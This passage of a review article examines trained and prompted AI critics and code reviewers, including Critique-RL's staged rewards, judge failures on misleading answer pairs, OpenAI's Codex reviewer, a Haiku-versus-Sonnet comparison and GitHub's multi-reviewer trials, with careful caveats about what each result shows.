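*Critique-RL* changes both the subject and the answering model, and measures verdicts separately from revised answers. The critic and the answering model start from the same Qwen2.5 model, with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The answering model learns to solve problems and to revise its answers after a critique, and then stays fixed. The critic first learns by SFT from 6,000 critiques written by a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a stronger teacher.

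The researchers first tried rewards that depend only on the answers before and after revision. Rewarding a correct revised answer and rewarding an improvement over the first answer both produced the overly conservative critic described earlier. They then gave 1 point for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This critic asked for changes too often and spoiled correct answers more often. Under each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts got better on one group of answers, correct or incorrect, and worse on the other.

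They therefore split the reinforcement learning into two stages of 500 steps:

1. The critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the first answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. A small penalty discourages it from moving far from its SFT version.
2. The critic also earns a point if the revised answer is correct. The reward is

   *R* = *r* + *β*₁*v* − *β*₂*D*,

   where *r* is 1 for a correct revision, *v* is 1 for a correct verdict, and *D* measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved from those it had after stage 1.

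With *β*₁ = 0.2, a critique with the right verdict that leads to a correct revision earns 1.2 before the penalty. A correct revision after a wrong verdict earns 1, and a right verdict with a failed revision earns 0.2. Elsewhere the paper gives *β*₁ as 0.9, and it reports that the results were not sensitive to the setting.

Both stages contributed to accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. With the 3-billion-parameter models, 48.6% of revised answers were correct after the full method, compared with 47.6% without stage 1 and 45.9% without stage 2.

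The next table covers the 7-billion-parameter models. The critic trained on problems from the first three sets but not the last two.

| Test | Correct before critique (%) | After critique, SFT only (%) | After critique, *Critique-RL* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| SVAMP (unseen) | 80.3 | 83.0 | 89.7 |
| TheoremQA (unseen) | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 |

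The researchers report an average gain of 5.7 points on the two unseen tests, but the results differ greatly. The critic's help removed almost half of the errors on SVAMP, which consists of simple word problems much like those in GSM8K, but about one error in 40 on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. TheoremQA is also much harder for the answering model, so its low gain could come from the new subjects, the difficulty or both.

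### The same critic with stronger answering models

The researchers also paired the 7-billion-parameter critic with two answering models it had not trained with, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the table, the constant verdict is the accuracy of a critic that always gives whichever verdict is right more often, which is "correct" on MATH-500 (a set of 500 MATH problems) and "wrong" on TheoremQA.

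| Answering model and test | Correct before critique (%) | Constant verdict (%) | Right verdicts: SFT | Right verdicts: *Critique-RL* | Correct revisions: SFT | Correct revisions: *Critique-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, MATH-500 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| R1 distillation, TheoremQA | 21.6 | 78.4 | 24.4 | 51.1 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
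| Qwen2.5-72B, TheoremQA | 21.4 | 78.6 | 23.0 | 46.6 | 21.6 | 23.5 |

On MATH-500, the critic's verdicts transferred well to a reasoning model and a 72-billion-parameter model, one of which had ten times as many parameters as the critic. They beat always giving the same verdict by 8 and 10 points, whereas after SFT alone the critic had done no better than approving everything. The revised answers improved much less, by 2.0 and 1.2 points, partly because these models had fewer errors left to fix. Their remaining errors were probably also harder to fix. The critic's help removed about 23% of its usual partner's errors on MATH, but only 13% of the reasoning model's and 6% of the 72-billion-parameter model's on MATH-500.

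On TheoremQA, the *Critique-RL* critic's verdicts were right 51% and 47% of the time, while a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right 78% to 79% of the time. The *Critique-RL* critic still doubled the accuracy of the earlier methods, as the paper reports. The SFT critic did far worse because it approved at least two thirds of the wrong answers.

When the reasoning model revised its answers on TheoremQA, its accuracy rose by 8.1 points with the SFT critic and by 8.8 with *Critique-RL*, although the latter's verdicts were right twice as often. Much of the gain may come from simply having a second attempt. The 72-billion-parameter model started only 2 points above the 7-billion one on TheoremQA, so something other than ability, such as the way the test checks answers, may be limiting all of these scores.

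The researchers also describe good results on news summaries as generalisation, but they trained a new critic for this on 5,000 articles from the same collection as the test articles. The experiment shows that the method works on another task, but it doesn't test whether a mathematics critic can judge summaries. Together, the experiments show where the gains from training carry over, but none includes a larger prompted critic, so they don't show whether a large model would have done better on TheoremQA.

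### Harder problems and better-hidden flaws

LLMBar is a benchmark that includes deliberately misleading pairs of answers, in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Huang and colleagues ran the small fine-tuned judges on its four misleading sets. The judges picked the right answer between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 did so between 64.2% and 76.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the small judges systematically chose the wrong answer that looked better. On a fifth set without misleading pairs, they were right 53% to 70% of the time, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4.

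Huang and colleagues suspect that good results on familiar tests come partly from the same surface features. In ordinary data, better answers are often more polished too, so a judge that rewards polish can score well without finding any flaws. This matters more for a critic than for a judge, because people need a critic most when a wrong answer looks right.

Competitive programming was also a hard case for CriticGPT, and an early version gave contractors no significant help with it. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a good critic had plenty of room to help. But McAleese and colleagues did not test a version with the search, so the result is weak evidence about the final system. They expect this kind of test to become more informative as critics improve.

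### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

If a small judge is reliable only on familiar cases, a developer can use it for those and a large model for the rest. Huang and colleagues built a system called CascadedEval that does this. For each judgment, it measures how widely the judge's predicted probabilities are spread over possible next words, since a wide spread suggests uncertainty. It then subtracts the same measure for the judge's base model, to try to isolate the confidence that comes from fine-tuning. GPT-4 re-evaluates the half of cases where the judge is least confident.

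Averaged over four tests, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM was right 69.7% of the time and GPT-4 78.9%. Using a confidence measure to decide which of JudgeLM's cases to send to GPT-4 gave 77.5% accuracy at half of GPT-4's cost. Sending a random half should give about 74.3%, so the confidence measure added about 3 points. The same method with Auto-J reached 77.2%, also about 3 points above what a random half would give. The benefit was largest on the safety comparisons in SALAD-Bench, a subject JudgeLM was not specifically trained on. There the method raised JudgeLM's accuracy by about 14 points, to 96.4%, close to GPT-4's 98.8%.

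## Evidence from code review on real pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program that other developers can comment on before it becomes part of the project. AI reviewers now critique many developers' pull requests, and the developers decide whether to act on the critiques. This field data covers far more critiques than any laboratory study. But companies run the largest systems and usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a difference.

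### How OpenAI built its code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of two coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CriticGPT influenced the researchers' methods, but they considered it unsuitable for everyday use because it worked on simpler tasks.

They wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit was greater than the cost to the developer. The value of a comment is

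*P*(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − *P*(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the comment has to be about 86% likely to be correct. A comment about a typo that would waste 5 minutes is never worth making, because checking it takes 10.

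The team accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a noisy tool. OpenAI also uses automated checks while training models to write code. Those checks can flag anything suspicious, because a false alarm during training wastes no one's attention. The team therefore trained the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

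### Context, training and the underlying model

In OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers judged review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. With a default prompt and only the changed lines to read, GPT-5, a general model, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository (the project's complete code) and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training for review improved the results further.

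Access to the repository changed neither the model's size nor its training, so some of a critic's skill depends on what it can read and do. Most comparisons of small and large critics hold these factors fixed or ignore them.

The effect of review training is harder to isolate. OpenAI also trained GPT-5-Codex to build projects, fix bugs and reorganise large programs, so its differences from GPT-5 reflect both review training and general coding practice. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) credited the two together with much higher precision, the share of comments that are correct. The contribution of a stronger general model is the least clear. GPT-5.1-Codex beat GPT-5 on both precision and recall, the share of real problems that a reviewer catches, but its training also differed.

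CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, tested GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 on 25 difficult cases. GPT-5-Codex passed 64% and GPT-5 passed 60%, a gap of about one case. But GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments, and its precision was about 35% higher. The extra training seems to have taught the model more about which comments to leave out than about how to find additional bugs. CriticGPT's training, by contrast, also reduced the share of inserted bugs that it missed. CodeRabbit's test is small, and the company was evaluating a model for its own product.

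### What the use figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures are good evidence that developers find the reviewer useful. They don't show where its skill comes from, because OpenAI reported no results on the same pull requests for a small trained critic or for GPT-5 without dedicated review training. Developers might also change their code after half of the comments from a model without that training, if it were told to report only serious bugs it was sure about. The number of pull requests measures how widely developers use the product, which depends on price, convenience and OpenAI's existing customers as well as the reviewer's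 skill.

The figures don't include bugs that the reviewer missed. This matters most for code that Codex wrote. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. But the same underlying model writes and reviews that code, so it may overlook the same bugs in both roles.

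The team also tested the reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed. It found many of the serious problems, even with a small fraction of the computation Codex used to write the code. Its recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less time to reason.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of review comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub, found a similar response from developers. They marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot.

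This ranking is weak evidence of which reviewer finds bugs best. Missing or incorrect behaviour accounted for 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18.1% of Copilot's, which often concerned documentation or another way to write the same code. Such suggestions may be easier to accept. By design, Codex also flags only problems in its two most urgent categories on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. The strongest predictor of whether a developer resolved a comment was whether it included a code change ready to apply. Developers can also mark a comment as resolved without changing anything.

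Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Developers had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In the other 356 discussions, they rejected the comment 112 times because the existing code was intentional and 67 times because the comment was wrong. A larger model might make fewer factual mistakes, but it would not necessarily know why a team chose an unusual design.

### Supplying the missing context

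OpenAI has since given teams a way to provide this information. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes review rules that a team writes in a file in its repository. In one example, a developer tidying the code renames a notification that the program sends. The new version compiles without errors, but another OpenAI product that listens for the old name would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer that reads only the changed lines can't know this, but one of the repository's rules lists these notifications among the things that must not change.

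In OpenAI's test, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems with the rules and 58.3% without them. The test was bound to favour the rules because it counted violations of them, but it still shows how much a reviewer can gain from a few lines of information. Srikanth also found that broad rules could easily produce unnecessary comments, so a team has to choose its rules carefully.

A stronger general model helped much less in another test. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, an evaluation for CodeRabbit, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labelled bugs. The two tests used different bugs, so the gains aren't directly comparable. CodeRabbit's product also gives its models context, which may leave less for a stronger model to add.

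### A cheaper model that beat a more expensive one

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) compared five prompted models as code reviewers, with no extra training for the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, so the main evidence that Haiku is smaller is its price, about a quarter of Sonnet's per token.

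The team's own test had 150 samples. For 100 of them, a program inserted one known kind of bug, such as a missing check for an empty value, into one of eight code templates. The other 50 were real bug fixes from eight well-known projects. The team also ran both Claude models on a benchmark from the company Martian, with 50 real pull requests and 136 human-selected reference comments.

| Test and measure (%) | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
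|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, F1 | 84.7 | 79.6 |
| Real bug fixes, F1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Martian's pull requests, F1 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Martian's pull requests, precision | 32.6 | 35.3 |
| Martian's pull requests, recall | 41.2 | 22.1 |

Haiku's F1 score was about 13 times as high on inserted bugs as on real fixes, and Kumar, Bararia and Raj conclude that tests with inserted bugs greatly overstate what models can do. Most of the gap probably comes from how the team built its reference, because Haiku scored more than five times as high on Martian's real pull requests as on the team's own. Some overstatement is still plausible, since the changes with inserted bugs had a median of 5 lines and the real fixes had a median of 117.

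For the real fixes, a program marked as a bug every passage that the fix had removed or changed. Real fixes often include formatting and reorganisation, so the team acknowledges that some labels may be wrong. Haiku's hits and misses add up to 336 marked bugs in the 150 samples. Each synthetic sample has one bug, which leaves almost five for each real fix, and that seems too many. The team also does not describe restoring the faulty code before review. If the models saw the code as developers had merged it, the bugs were already gone and a good reviewer would have had little to report.

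To score the comments, a program first checked whether each one pointed to the right file, lay within five lines of a marked bug and named a compatible type of problem. A comment that met all three conditions counted as correct, even if its explanation was wrong. This check settled about 70% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the rest and could give half credit.

The work also has commercial ties. It was part of a project by VibeOps, which offers automated code review, and Raj belongs to the company's research group. All five models used the prompt from VibeOps's product. VibeOps pays for every review, so it benefits if a cheap model is good enough. Martian's benchmark is the better evidence here because VibeOps did not choose the pull requests or write the reference comments.

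### What Haiku's lead says about size

On Martian's benchmark, Haiku found 56 of the reference problems in 172 comments, and Sonnet found 30 in 85. Sonnet was slightly more precise, with about 35% of its comments matching a reference problem, compared with 33% of Haiku's. Much of Haiku's lead therefore comes from making more comments. Sonnet also scored higher on the team's own test when serious bugs counted for more.

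OpenAI's formula can be used to estimate when that willingness is worthwhile. If a developer needs 5 minutes to check each comment and loses another 10 to each false alarm, Haiku's 87 extra comments take 435 minutes to check, and the 61 false alarms among them take another 610. The other 26 comments are correct, so Haiku is the better reviewer only if each extra bug it catches saves more than about 40 minutes. If false alarms take no time beyond checking, the threshold falls to about 17 minutes.

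Kumar, Bararia and Raj used only one prompt, and a different one might reverse the result. Trębacz and colleagues found that instructions could move the same model from reporting only the most critical bugs to reporting everything it found, so Sonnet may be as good at finding bugs as Haiku but report fewer of them. A fair comparison would run both models with several such instructions and compare their recall at the same precision.

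Some evidence suggests a real difference in quality. Opus rated Haiku's reviews higher than Sonnet's on all four scales, including how specific the comments were and whether the suggested fixes were correct. Haiku averaged 2.95 out of 5 and Sonnet 2.63. Opus is also an Anthropic model, but that would not obviously favour either Haiku or Sonnet. Reviews with few comments may have received lower ratings, though, which would put Sonnet at a disadvantage.

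The result shows that a larger general model is not always the better critic. It is only weak evidence that size has no effect, because Haiku and Sonnet also differ in their post-training. It provides no evidence about the effect of critique-specific training.

### What a controlled field test can show

Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes an experiment on live pull requests in which GitHub compared Copilot's existing single reviewer with a version that combined several independent runs of a model into one review. With the combined version, the share of comments that led to code changes rose by 8%, according to an AI judge. Recall rose by 13.6%, and the cost per review fell by 8%. GitHub estimated recall from how much human review was still necessary, so the test covered missed problems as well as accepted comments.

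Later experiments covered 1.4 million pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The cheapest version of the reviewer, at a median of $0.19 per review, caught an estimated 57% of problems, and one at $1.18 caught 61%. GitHub tested the most expensive version, at $7.90, on 30,000 internal reviews, where it caught an estimated 67%.

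On GitHub's benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs for $3 per review, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Kumar, Bararia and Raj had concluded that combining models does not help. But they report lower recall for Haiku and a second model together than for Haiku alone, which is impossible if, as they describe, the combination keeps every finding from both.

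The trials measured how useful each version of Copilot's reviewer is to developers and what it costs. The versions differ in how many reviewers they use, which models they use and how Copilot filters the findings. GitHub did not compare a model with and without review training, or small and large models from one family, so its results cannot show how much of the reviewers' skill comes from training or from size.
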